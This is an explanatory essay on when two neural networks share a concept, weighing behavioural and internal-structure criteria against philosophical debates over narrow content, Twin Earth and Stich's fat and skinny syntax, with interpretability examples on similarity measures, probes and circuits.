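# When two neural networks share a concept: criteria from behaviour and from internal structure

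## Concepts, networks and what a criterion of identity must do

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Two networks can give the same answers but reach them by different internal steps. If two networks identify birds in photographs equally well, do they have the same concept of a bird? "Concept" here means whatever a thinker or a network uses to classify and reason about a kind of thing. This definition deliberately allows concepts to be told apart either by what a system does or by what happens inside it. Philosophers of mind have long disputed when two people share a concept, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, face the same question about networks whenever they compare two models.

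### Layers, activations and features

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The first layer takes the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and each later layer takes the output of the previous one, so a network with three layers computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) for an input x. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors.

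A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input. A layer of a thousand neurons produces a thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with a thousand axes. Stacking the activations for N inputs gives a table with N rows and one column per neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call this table the network's representation at that layer. Many methods for comparing two networks start with one such table from each network, both for the same inputs. The final layer gives the output. In a classifier, the output is a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

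A feature is a direction or a unit in activation space that responds to some property of the input. The simplest case is a single neuron, but a property may show up only in a weighted mixture of many neurons, which is a direction. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) explains one technique for finding these directions, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Researchers collect images that show the concept and images that do not, record a layer's activations for all of them, and fit a simple classifier that separates the two groups. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. If adding or subtracting that vector changes the network's predictions, the concept has some influence on them. However, if basketballs happen to be the only orange things in the collection, the vector for "basketball" may really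 be a vector for "orange".

A classifier that reads activations in this way is called a probe. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes a probe that reads the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual language model, at the position of the verb, and separates sentences with correct subject-verb agreement from sentences without it. In four of seventeen languages, the probe did no better than chance. On the whole, adding one language's direction to the activations while the model processed another language strengthened the model's preference for the grammatical sentence more than adding a random direction of the same size did.

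### Types, tokens and degrees of likeness

The word "same" covers several relations. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* starts with a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if one counts types and four if one counts tokens, which are the particular inscriptions. The same distinction applies to concepts. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who thinks about birds on Monday and again on Friday uses two instances of one concept. In a network, the activation that a particular photograph produces on a particular run is a token. Tokens in different networks are distinct, so saying that two networks share a concept means that their tokens belong to one type. The difficulty is in stating what makes them belong to that type.

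Sorting tokens into types requires an equivalence relation, which is a relation that is reflexive (everything bears it to itself), symmetric (if a bears it to b, then b bears it to a) and transitive (if a bears it to b and b bears it to c, then a bears it to c). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) explains that such a relation divides a collection into classes that do not overlap and leave nothing out. An equivalence relation can hold between distinct things, as "is the same size as" does.

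Similarity is different because it comes in degrees, and setting a threshold for sameness does not guarantee a transitive relation. For example, if the similarity of two numbers is 1 minus the gap between them, then among 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the first and second have similarity 0.7, as do the second and third, but the first and third have similarity 0.4. With a threshold of 0.6, the first counts as the same as the second, and the second as the same as the third, but the first does not count as the same as the third. A stricter threshold has the same problem with numbers that are closer together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* entry gives a more tangible example, a series of bicycles in which each differs slightly from the one before and the last shares no part with the first.

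Most measures that compare networks return graded scores, which for many purposes are more informative than a yes-or-no answer. But if we extend a finding from network A to B because the two score 0.9, and then from B to C for the same reason, it may not hold for C.

### Choosing which differences to ignore

A criterion of identity for things of some kind states that two of them are identical if and only if they stand in a certain relation (the wording is close to that of Litland (2024), *Criteria of Identity*). In a classic example from the logician Gottlob Frege, the direction of line a is the same as the direction of line b if and only if a and b are parallel. This criterion ignores where the lines lie and how long they are. A criterion for the positions of lines would have to take into account where they lie.

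For activations, Klabunde and colleagues make the choice explicit by listing transformations. Two tables of activations are equivalent relative to a group of transformations if a transformation in the group turns one table into the other. Suppose, for example, that a toy layer with two neurons produces (3, 1) for a sparrow and (0, 2) for a lorry.

| Second network's activations (sparrow; lorry) | What changed | Distance between the two points |
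|---|---|---|
| (1, 3); (2, 0) | order of the neurons | unchanged, about 3.2 |
| (−1, 3); (−2, 0) | a quarter turn of the axes | unchanged, about 3.2 |
| (8, 6); (5, 7) | a shift by 5 on both axes | unchanged, about 3.2 |
| (6, 2); (0, 4) | everything doubled | doubled, about 6.3 |
| (3, 10); (0, 20) | second neuron stretched tenfold | about 10.4 |

Almost no one thinks the order of the neurons should matter, since the numbering is arbitrary. The last row is more contentious. Multiplying one neuron's activation by ten is an invertible linear transformation, and if the next layer is linear, it can undo this by dividing the matching weights by ten, so the network's output need not change. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argued for this reason that a measure should ignore all invertible linear transformations. Adding shifts to these gives the affine maps, the widest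 group in common use.

Kornblith and colleagues objected that this ignores too much. If a layer has more neurons than the researcher has inputs, then any two tables of full rank (tables in which no row is a mixture of the others) count as equivalent, whatever the networks have learned. They also pointed out that linear transformations affect the training process. The measure they proposed ignores rotations, reflections and a uniform change of scale, such as the doubling in the table, but not the stretching of a single neuron. Even ignoring rotations can be too much, because in some word representations each axis has its own meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", and rotating the axes destroys that meaning.

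Any choice of group gives an equivalence relation, which a threshold on similarity does not guarantee. The relation is reflexive because leaving a table unchanged is a permitted transformation, symmetric because every permitted transformation has an inverse, and transitive because applying two permitted transformations in succession is also a permitted transformation.

A criterion can also fail by ignoring too little. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) rotated the hidden axes of five language models and adjusted the neighbouring weights so that each model's outputs stayed the same. Karasan then applied a statistical procedure that counts the directions in which a text's activations vary more than expected by chance. The procedure estimates chance by shuffling each neuron's values separately, and those values depend on where the axes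 point. After the rotation, the count changed for a median of 79% of the texts. When the count was used to judge whether a text contained the evidence for an answer, a median of 26% of the verdicts flipped. Rerunning the shuffle with a new random seed and no rotation flipped none of 1,200 verdicts. Karasan rightly concludes that a number that depends on the axes cannot be a property of the function the network computes, though it may still describe one network in its own coordinates.

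### What exact duplicates share

Two thinkers can differ in what their words apply to, and no comparison of this sort can detect that difference. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical make-up, "XYZ" for short, instead of H₂O. This liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and in 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ on Earth and his exact double Oscar₂ on Twin Earth have the same feelings and the same interior monologue, and both say "water", but Oscar₁'s word applies to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", because what a word applies to depends on more than the speaker's psychological state.

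Philosophers soon extended the argument from words to thoughts. They call what a mental state is about, so far as it depends on the thinker's surroundings, its broad content. Its narrow content is the part that exact duplicates must share wherever they live. The surroundings can also be social. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* retells Tyler Burge's case of a man who wrongly believes he has arthritis in his thigh, when arthritis affects only joints. If his community used the word for rheumatoid ailments generally, the same man with the same inner life would have a different belief, and possibly a true one. Gabriel Segal objects that someone who thinks arthritis can occur in a thigh does not have the concept of arthritis. Others doubt that narrow content exists, and still others hold that many beliefs have both kinds of content.

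The consequence for networks is the same however that dispute is settled. If two copies of one network, with identical weights, receive the same inputs on Earth and on Twin Earth, they produce the same activations and outputs. Comparing tables of those activations and outputs therefore cannot reveal a difference in broad content. Such comparisons bear only on what duplicates share. How finely to divide what they share is a separate question, which Stich addresses when he argues that syntax sorts mental states more finely than narrow content does.

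### Behaviour, internal structure and a definition that uses both

Some criteria for sharing a concept are based on behaviour. By these criteria, a system has the concept of a bird if it applies the label to birds but not to bats and draws the right sort of conclusions, and two systems share the concept if they do these things alike. Such criteria are easy to apply because outputs, unlike hidden neurons, have an agreed meaning, so the "bird" scores of two networks can be compared without a rotation to align them. The weakness is that behavioural equivalence is always relative to a stated set of inputs, so the result depends on which inputs are chosen. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may agree merely because the test images are easy, and that unusual inputs tend to make them disagree.

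The other family of criteria concerns the internal state that produces the behaviour and how it does so. Cognitive scientists lean towards this approach for people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they now usually treat concepts as mental representations rather than abilities, but this common practice does not show that the behavioural criterion is mistaken.

The two families of criteria can disagree. Networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar activations, and a high similarity score between activations does not ensure similar outputs. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives an extreme example for one common class of networks. The construction adds groups of spare neurons to a network that copy another network's features but have no net effect on the output. It then duplicates and enlarges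 these groups until they dominate the comparison. The similarity score approaches its maximum of 1, although the two networks compute entirely different functions. Ordinary training may never produce such a network, but a high score alone cannot rule it out.

Freiesleben's definition uses both internal structure and behaviour. A part U of a model represents a learned concept C if it meets two conditions. The first, coactivation, concerns internal activity and requires that U become active when the model receives instances of C. The second, functional role, concerns behaviour and requires that removing or manipulating U take away or change what C contributes to the model's predictions. In Freiesleben's example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active each time the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems once that part is removed.

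The second condition is demanding. Bau and colleagues linked up to 37 units in the image classifier ResNet to the concept "airplane" by checking whether a unit's strongest activations fell on the region of the picture that a person had marked. They required an overlap of only 4%, and even their best examples reached only about 30%. When a follow-up study removed units, performance on the affected class fell by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that deleting all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to the recognition of airplanes. That is a guess about what an experiment would show, but the burden of proof seems to fall on anyone who says that those units are the network's concept of an airplane.

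The definition is incomplete as a criterion of identity *between* networks. It fixes C beforehand, usually through human labels, so two networks could each contain a part that qualifies as "airplane" and have little else in common. It also does not cover concepts that two networks share but no human has. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and Freiesleben grants that concepts can also be learned to different degrees. A child may, for example, add positive numbers well but struggle with negative ones. Setting a pass mark for either condition can bring back the problem with thresholds.

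### Findings and probes that have to travel

The choice of criterion matters in practice because researchers study particular networks and hope to learn about others. A researcher who finds a circuit, a group of components that together perform some function, in the language model GPT-2 may want to know which other models have it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that one must first say what "the same circuit" means. The index numbers of its components can't identify a circuit across models, since the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five ways circuits might correspond: their function, their position in the network, the stage of training at which they appear, their relations to other components, and the geometrical configuration they occupy.

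These can give different answers about the same networks. Trott examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word piece. The sample was the Pythia family of language models in four sizes, with nine training runs of each size that differed in their random starting point. Such heads tended to emerge at about the same time everywhere, after around a thousand training steps, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the leading head attended one step back. Where in the network they sat varied a good deal more. A claim about timing would have carried over from one run to the next far better than a claim about place. (Trott adds that an attention pattern alone does not establish what a head is for.)

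A linear probe has one weight for each neuron in the layer it reads. If an engineer rotates that layer's axes and adjusts the neighbouring weights to compensate, the network behaves exactly as before, but the probe now reads along the wrong direction. Rotating the probe in the same way fixes it, which is easy because the engineer knows the rotation. The same is true of a monitor, which is a probe that checks a running network for signs of some unwanted behaviour. When two networks were trained separately, nobody knows in advance which rotation would make a probe from one work on the other, and there may be no rotation or other simple map that would.

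## Stich's argument that syntax sorts mental states more finely than narrow content

Two thinkers who are not exact duplicates may still have much in common internally, so a criterion of identity must specify how much they must share to count as having the same belief or concept. The philosopher Stephen Stich compared sorting mental states by their narrow content with sorting them by their syntax, by which he means their place in a web of causes and effects. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich (2011) argues that the syntactic sorting is much finer and that a science of the mind needs the finer one. The essay first appeared in *Meaning in Mind* (Loewer and Rey 1991), a collection of sixteen contributions by critics of Jerry Fodor, with his reply to each. Fodor was a philosopher who defended both ordinary talk of beliefs and the idea that the mind is a kind of computer.

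### The Autonomy argument and Fodor's answer

The dispute goes back to 1978, when Stich argued that Putnam's Twin Earth story makes trouble for any psychology built on ordinary beliefs and desires. He calls this the Autonomy argument. It has two premises:

1. Any state or property that a psychological explanation properly uses must supervene on the person's current, internal, physical state. In other words, two people cannot differ in that property unless they also differ physically inside.
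2. Ordinary belief properties, such as believing that Eisenhower played golf, do not supervene on that internal state.

Stich argues from two premises, one about explanation and one about belief, that psychological explanations should not use ordinary belief properties. He calls the premise about explanation the principle of psychological autonomy, and in 1978 he thought it too obvious to need much support. The premise about belief comes from the Twin Earth thought experiment. Stich's double on Twin Earth also says "Eisenhower played golf", but the double's belief is about a different statesman, so one belief could be true while the other is false. On the ordinary understanding, beliefs that are true under different conditions have different contents.

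Many critics rejected one premise or the other. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor accepted the point about ordinary belief, at least for argument's sake, and tried to prove the autonomy principle. *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991), a review of the book, reconstructs his reasoning. Science should group things by their causal powers, and the mental states of exact duplicates have the same causal powers, so psychology should group them together. Oscar₁'s request for water gets him H₂O while his double's gets him XYZ, but this doesn't show that their causal powers differ, because causal powers have to be compared in the same circumstances. Two people's muscles may be equally strong even if one lifts a chair and the other fails to lift a chair that is nailed to the floor.

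A harder objection arises if we describe behaviour by what people say instead of by the sounds they make. Suppose that XYZ boils at 101°C. When both Oscars utter "Water boils at 100°C", one says something true and the other something false, so their beliefs seem to have different effects. Jones and colleagues found Fodor's answers to this unconvincing. They granted him the autonomy principle anyway, because without it Twin Earth does not threaten ordinary psychology, and no defence is needed. By then Stich himself was no longer sure that the principle was true.

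Fodor responded by replacing ordinary content with narrow content, which he defined as a function from contexts to broad contents. For a thought *t*, let N*ₜ*(*c*) be the broad content that *t* would have in context *c*. For the thought that Oscar expresses with "Water is wet", N*ₜ*(Earth) is that H₂O is wet, and N*ₜ*(Twin Earth) is that XYZ is wet. Two thoughts *a* and *b* share narrow content if N*ₐ*(*c*) = N*ᵦ*(*c*) for every context *c*. Exact duplicates pass this test, because each would think about the same things as the other if he were in the other's circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a context must include the surroundings in which the thinker acquired the concept, because flying Oscar to Twin Earth would not immediately change what his thoughts are about.

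### Putting content in brackets

The narrow content of a particular thought is hard to put into words. The English sentence "Water is wet" is about H₂O, so it expresses only the broad content that the thought has on Earth. Fodor suggested mentioning the English sentence as a way to "sneak up on" the content that Oscar and his double share. Stich thought that Fodor had made his own position look weaker than it was, and he supplied a notation for it. A state has the narrow content [p] if its broad content is p, or if it is physically identical to the matching state of a duplicate whose state has the broad content p. So "[water is wet]" applies to both Oscar's thought and his double's.

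One state can have several bracketed contents. Stich adapts Putnam's example in which cooking pots are made of aluminium in the south of a country and of molybdenum in the north, where people call molybdenum "aluminium". Southern Sam and Northern Sam are exact duplicates who know next to nothing about metals, and both say "Pots are typically made of aluminium." Southern Sam's belief is about aluminium and Northern Sam's is about molybdenum. Because they are duplicates, each belief has both the narrow content [pots are typically made of aluminium] and [pots are typically made of molybdenum]. Stich sees no harm in this, since the notation makes ordinary descriptions apply to more states, and two of these broader descriptions may apply to the same state.

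Stich adds a detail about experts that raises a bigger problem than he mentions. A northern metallurgist who can tell the two metals apart by sight and touch believes that pots are made of molybdenum, so her belief has the corresponding bracketed content, but probably not the aluminium one. A duplicate of her in the south would see that the pots there were not made of the metal she calls "aluminium", and so would hardly believe, of real aluminium, that pots are typically made of it. By the same reasoning, a southern metallurgist's belief has only the aluminium content.

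Sharing a bracketed content is therefore not transitive. The northern expert shares one with Northern Sam, and Northern Sam shares another with the southern expert, but the two experts share none, so the relation cannot sort beliefs into separate types. Requiring two states to have exactly the same bracketed contents would restore transitivity, but then the northern expert and Northern Sam would differ in narrow content even though both believe that pots are made of molybdenum. This contradicts the rule that Stich's main argument relies on, that states with the same broad content also have the same narrow content.

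### Fat and skinny syntax

The other way of sorting mental states comes from the computational picture of the mind. In this picture, every belief is a brain state with a syntactic form, much like that of a written sentence, and thinking is a sequence of such states. Fodor calls the mind "a syntax-driven machine" because the mechanism that takes a person from one state to the next responds only to syntactic form.

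People often explain this picture by imagining a "belief box" in the head with sentences stored inside it. Stich, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, thinks the image misleads because it suggests that examining that part of the brain alone would reveal a state's syntax. In *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, Devitt (1991) distinguishes form, a thing's physical shape, from syntax, its role in a system of representations. A sentence has the same syntax whether it is written or spoken, though ink and sound have very different forms. Conversely, two printed copies of "Dad is cooking" can have the same form but different syntax, if Dad is the cook in one and the food being cooked in the other.

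A brain state therefore has its syntactic type because of what it interacts with. In a passage that he quotes from his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich describes how a theorist would assign the types:

1. The theorist specifies a class of abstract syntactic objects, such as the formulas of a logical language.
2. For each person, the theorist proposes a mapping from types of brain state to those objects. The mapping may differ from person to person, so quite different neural states can count as the same formula.
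3. The theorist states the laws of thought as relations between formulas. Devitt's example is that a person who believes a conditional and its antecedent (the "if" part) tends to infer the consequent (the "then" part).

As Devitt pointed out, the 1983 passage allows two standards for deciding whether states in two people belong to the same syntactic type. Stich later named them *skinny* and *fat* syntax. Two states have the same skinny syntax if they interact causally with other internal states in pretty much the same way, so that one system of formal relations captures both patterns. They have the same fat syntax if they also interact causally with stimuli and behaviour in pretty much the same way. Stich says that he always meant the fat standard, but that most of his argument works with either.

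Fat syntax supervenes on the physical state of the whole organism, so exact duplicates always share it. People who are not duplicates can share it too, since "pretty much the same" allows small differences. That standard is also a matter of degree, so sameness of fat syntax, like any threshold on similarity, may not be transitive.

### The argument and its two cases

Narrow content and fat syntax both ignore the difference between Earth and Twin Earth, which might suggest that they sort states in the same way. Stich argues that they do not, and that the mismatch makes narrow content unfit for science. In numbered steps, the argument runs:

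1. The mechanisms that control cognitive processes are sensitive only to the syntactic properties of mental states.
2. The true generalisations about these processes therefore follow syntactic lines, with different patterns of cause and effect for states of different syntactic types.
3. Two states with the same fat syntax may always have the same narrow content, give or take a little.
4. Two states with the same narrow content often differ in fat syntax.
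5. The vocabulary of narrow content is therefore too coarse to state many of the true generalisations about cognitive processes.

Suppose that the states with a certain narrow content N fall into two syntactic types, F₁ and F₂, and that seeing a cat produces F₁ states but never F₂ states. A theorist can state a true law about the effect of seeing a cat by referring to F₁, but not by referring only to N, because "seeing a cat produces N" is true of some people and false of others, and narrow content alone doesn't distinguish these people.

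Stich supports step 4 with two kinds of case. The first involves Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. Suppose Keller and Stich each come to believe that there is a fat cat in the room because someone they trust tells them so. Their beliefs have the same broad content, so they have the same narrow content, [there is a fat cat in the room]. But Stich could also have acquired this belief by seeing or hearing a cat, and Keller could not. Since the two states have very different links with stimuli, they differ in fat syntax. Colour blindness is a less dramatic example. Jones and colleagues go much further, pointing out that common sense will attribute the thought that a fat cat is on the mat to a sighted adult, a blind person, a small child and even another cat. They doubt that a serious psychology would have much use for a category that wide.

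The Keller case depends entirely on links with stimuli, so it does not establish a difference in skinny syntax. To establish one, Stich turns to people who reason differently. Suppose two people believe that if it rained, the path is wet. Both also believe that the path is not wet. One concludes that it did not rain, and the other draws no conclusion. (Devitt cites considerable evidence that people are bad at this inference, modus tollens, so the second person is not unusual.) We would normally credit both with the same two beliefs, and hence with the same narrow contents. But the second person's beliefs do not interact as the first person's do. If the two people differ in this way across many inferences, their states differ even in skinny syntax.

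On Stich's account, a state's syntactic type consists in how it interacts with other states, so if the two people's mental machinery differs enough, their beliefs differ in type. This rules out the obvious reply that they have the same beliefs and process them differently. That reply would work if syntactic types were shapes in the head, because the same sentence could then be in both people's belief boxes and be processed differently. The drawback of Stich's account is that a general difference in how two people reason changes the type of nearly every belief they have.

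| Way of sorting | Twin Earth duplicates | Keller and Stich | Acute and poor reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad content | different | same | same |
| Narrow content, in brackets | same | same | same |
| Skinny syntax | same | left open by the case | different |
| Fat syntax | same | different | different |

Step 3 is needed to show that syntax sorts mental states more finely than narrow content, not just differently, but the conclusion does not depend on it. If step 3 were false, each way of sorting would separate some states that the other groups together, and narrow content would still fail to match the syntactic laws. A possible counterexample to step 3 is a woman on Twin Earth whose brain differs slightly from every brain on Earth. Her "Water is wet" thought may have the same causal links as an Earthling's, and so the same fat syntax. Yet no one on Earth is her duplicate, so on a literal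 reading of Stich's definition her thought does not have the narrow content [water is wet]. Counting merely possible duplicates would fix this, and Stich's use of "may" and "give or take a little" suggests that he did not want to rely much on step 3.

### Taylor's objection

In both of his cases, Stich infers that beliefs with the same broad content have the same narrow content. The bracket notation guarantees this inference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as the notation's chief difficulty. An expert chemist and someone who knows water only as the clear stuff in lakes both believe that water is wet, so the notation gives their beliefs the same narrow content, even though they have very different conceptions of water. Saul Kripke's puzzle about Pierre shows the problem within one person. Pierre grows up in France believing "Londres est jolie", later moves to London,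 comes to believe "London is not pretty", and never realises that both names refer to the same city. His beliefs contradict each other in broad content, although he has made no error of reasoning. To explain why Pierre is not irrational, narrow content must be able to differ where broad content is the same. A defender of narrow content could therefore agree with everything Stich says about Keller and conclude only that the brackets define narrow content badly.

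Kenneth Taylor pressed a version of this objection, which Stich answers in a long note. Fodor's official definition makes narrow content a function from contexts to broad contents, and two functions can agree on one context and differ on another. Keller's thought and Stich's have the same broad content in our context, but if their broad contents would differ in even one other context, the thoughts have different narrow contents and the counterexample fails. One such context might be a planet where the household pets feel just like cats but look and sound nothing like them. Keller's thought, formed there through touch, might be about those animals, while a thought tied to the look of a cat might not be.

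Stich replies that he does not know how to apply the definition. He asks whether being in Keller's context would require him to be deaf and blind, or to have lived her life. His complaint is fair, because Fodor's test gives no clear results until someone says what belongs to the context and what belongs to the thinker. If the context includes a person's senses, putting Stich in Keller's context would change Stich.

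Stich also argues that the definition would not help Fodor even if it were clear. To escape the argument, the function account would have to sort thoughts just as fat syntax does, and Fodor gave no reason to expect that. If the account separates Keller's thought from Stich's, it would presumably also separate the thoughts of people who differ much less. Perhaps only exact duplicates would then share a narrow content, and laws that covered only exact duplicates would be of no use to psychology.

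That last step is weaker than the rest. Small differences between two people matter to the function account only if they change what a thought is about in some context, and many may never do so. Fat syntax faces the same danger, since no two people have exactly the same causal links. Stich avoids it by asking only that the patterns be basically the same, and Fodor could ask the same of functions. The reply also changes Stich's claim. Narrow content is too coarse when defined by brackets but may be too fine when defined by functions, in which case step 3 fails and syntax is no longer the finer of the two. Under either definition, no one has shown that narrow content and syntax match.

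### Descriptions that shift with the conversation

Stich's second complaint is that whether people will say someone believes that p depends partly on the conversation in which the question comes up. This complaint does not depend on how finely narrow content sorts mental states. According to Stich, changing the setting can lead competent speakers to judge that a state clearly has the content p, or that it clearly does not. *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book, presents cases in which such judgements depend on the subject's other beliefs or on what the subject's words refer to.

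Stich's best-known case is Mrs. T, based on a real woman with a degenerative brain disease. Mrs. T was born in 1880 and was deeply shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. Late in life she began to lose her memory. Shortly before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer that he had been assassinated, but she could not say whether assassinated people die, what death is, or whether she herself was dead. Stich maintains that we would no longer describe her as believing that McKinley was assassinated, because the rest of her beliefs had become too unlike our own. In his view, saying what someone believes is a kind of similarity judgement, which is why such descriptions are vague and vary with context.

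If this is right, narrow content has the same problem, since Fodor's function and Stich's brackets both start from broad content and then discount the surroundings. Adding duplicates of a category's members does not stop its boundaries from shifting.

The examples are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich says his 1983 analysis relied on his own intuitions and those of a handful of colleagues and graduate students. He had since become sceptical of that method because a growing body of research suggested that philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's. It is also not obvious that syntax escapes the charge, and Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues that Stich's theory has exactly the same structure as one kind of theory based on narrow content.

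### From mechanisms to laws

Stich's argument assumes the computational picture of the mind, which he accepts only for argument's sake because Fodor was one of its most eloquent advocates. Crane challenges this picture in *The Language of Thought*, denying that a mental language could have a syntax without meaning. Stich himself doubted that his syntactic account fitted connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks.

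Granting this picture, Stich applies Fodor's own test for saving ordinary psychology. The states that a science of the mind posits must have causal powers, be evaluable as true or false, and largely obey the generalisations of common sense. Stich concludes that Fodor meets only the first condition. He argues that Fodor fails the second partly because content descriptions are so unstable, and the third because narrow content does not match the syntactic types that have the causal powers.

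Stich's conclusion about common-sense generalisations goes further than his premises support. Fodor held that psychological laws can concern content even though the underlying mechanisms concern only syntax. Devitt quotes his comparison with height. Tall parents tend to have tall children, and genes explain why, but tallness does not appear in the genetic explanation. In unpublished remarks that Devitt also quotes, Fodor said he expected the states that fall under one psychological law to be quite varied in their syntax, since different computations can have similar effects. If so, Keller and Stich can both obey the law that people who believe there is a cat in the room and want to avoid cats tend to leave. Step 2 is true of the mechanisms, but it does not rule out coarser laws. Stich shows that narrow content misses many fine generalisations, but he would need a further argument to show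 that the coarse ones are mostly false.

Devitt thinks that Fodor's appeal to levels fails, but he doesn't side with Stich. He divides mental processes into those that lead from thought to thought, from sensory input to thought, and from thought to behaviour. He argues that the comparison with computers supports a purely syntactic account of only the first kind. To explain why seeing a certain animal produces a thought about echidnas rather than platypuses, a theory has to mention the thought's links with echidna-like inputs, which Devitt counts as part of its narrow *meaning*. So when Stich says that by "syntax" he meant fat syntax, Devitt compares him to a vegetable grower who claims to use only natural fertilisers, then explains that he meant natural fertilisers plus any artificial ones needed to keep the vegetables alive.

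The philosopher Ned Block proposed that a state's narrow content is its conceptual role, the part it plays in reasoning and in leading from sensory input to behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the worry that this is too "syntactic" to count as content at all. Narrow content of this kind would probably separate Keller from Stich, and the acute reasoner from the poor one, much as fat syntax does. Stich's claim that syntax is finer therefore holds against narrow content derived from broad content by discounting the surroundings, most clearly his own brackets, but not against every notion of narrow content.

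Both men later changed their views. By 1995 Fodor had given up the idea that narrow content matters to psychology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Stich, replying to the philosopher Frances Egan, conceded that he had naively expected all serious psychology to become computational. Instead, research on how people form beliefs and preferences, and on how children come to understand other minds, was flourishing and was full of talk about beliefs and desires. He concluded that content does seem to have a role in scientific psychology, though he added that these fields might turn out to use a different notion of content from the everyday one. He was puzzled that they did so well with categories that group states in Einstein's head with states in a dog's.

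The distinction between fat and skinny syntax is the most useful part of the argument for comparing two networks, because it makes explicit which causal links a criterion counts. Stich's cases help less with networks that give the same answers. Keller and Stich respond differently when a cat walks in, and the two reasoners give different answers to a logic problem, so an observer with the right tests could tell each pair apart without looking inside. Two systems that gave the same output for every input could still differ in fat syntax if their internal states were linked in different ways, but neither case shows this.

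## Comparing syntactic types between two thinkers or two networks

Stich assumes that states in different heads can belong to the same syntactic type. Otherwise, each law of thought would cover only one person. In his 1983 book, he asked what it would take for two people who speak different languages to have the same mental sentence. According to Aydede, Stich considered whether the two brain states might share a physical shape, a meaning or a causal role. He quickly dismissed shape and thought meaning too unstable for science, which left causal role. Anyone who says that two networks share a concept because of what happens inside them faces much the same choice.

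### How causal roles could fix types

A theorist needs some way to say that a state in one head and a state in another have the same causal role. Aydede uses a method that philosophers developed for defining the terms of a scientific theory. In simplified form, suppose that a theory T describes every causal link among the stimuli s₁, s₂, …, the beliefs B₁, B₂, … and the pieces of behaviour b₁, b₂, …. Replacing the name of each belief with a variable gives:

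There are states x₁, x₂, … such that T(s₁, s₂, …; x₁, x₂, …; b₁, b₂, …).

Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence. It is true of a person if some states in her brain have the links that T describes. One of her states belongs to type 1 if it fills the place of x₁ while other states of hers fill the other places. Two people share that type if T is true of both, even if the states that fill the place of x₁ are quite different neurologically.

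This can work even if brain states do not look like sentences. Aydede points out that Stich uses formulas only as labels for the places in T, and Stich more or less acknowledged this. The philosopher Brian Loar defined the *contents* of beliefs in the same way, but with propositions as the labels. If causal roles are not distinctive enough to pick out the content that water is wet, replacing the propositions with formulas will not make them distinctive enough.

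The method also requires that no two places in T be alike, and Aydede quotes an example from Ned Block in which two are. Cats are grown-up kittens, dogs are grown-up puppies, and both are animals. If T contains only these links, then swapping "cat" with "dog" and "kitten" with "puppy" leaves its structure unchanged, so nothing in T determines which of two states is the cat concept. Links to stimuli would distinguish the states, because one responds to miaowing and the other to barking. Fat syntax includes those links and skinny syntax does not, so two concepts can have the same skinny syntax but different fat syntax.

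### Laws that cover everyone and laws that cover one person

Aydede's main objection concerns which generalisations go into T. Stich's examples are mostly logical ones, such as the rule that people infer B from A and "if A, then B". These hold whatever A and B are, so they don't distinguish between beliefs of the same logical form. Someone who believes the right conditional can infer any conclusion from "Rex is a cat" or from "Rex is a dog".

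To separate the two, T must also contain generalisations about particular concepts, such as that people who come to think something is a cow typically come to think it is an animal. People differ in which of these generalisations hold for them. According to Aydede, this brings back the problem Stich found with content, which is that the identity of a belief depends on the person's other beliefs.

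Mrs. T had lost her memory but could still say that McKinley had been assassinated. Stich thought her case supported his view. He imagined telling her, "If McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio," and her replying that, in that case, he is buried in Ohio. Stich thought a syntactic theory could describe this inference more easily than ordinary psychology could, because her state still follows the rule for conditionals.

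Aydede replies that the rule would explain Mrs. T's answer equally well if her state were of some other type. To establish that she has the same type of state as someone who understands assassination, the theorist needs a more specific link, such as the one from "assassinated" to "dead". Mrs. T lacks this link, because when asked whether McKinley is dead, she says she doesn't know.

Stich might answer that he types states by their potential links, not by the other beliefs a person happens to have. But the link from "assassinated" to "dead" could come either from a stored belief that assassinated people die, together with the rule for conditionals, or from a special rule for that one inference. In either case, Mrs. T has lost the potential link as well as the actual one.

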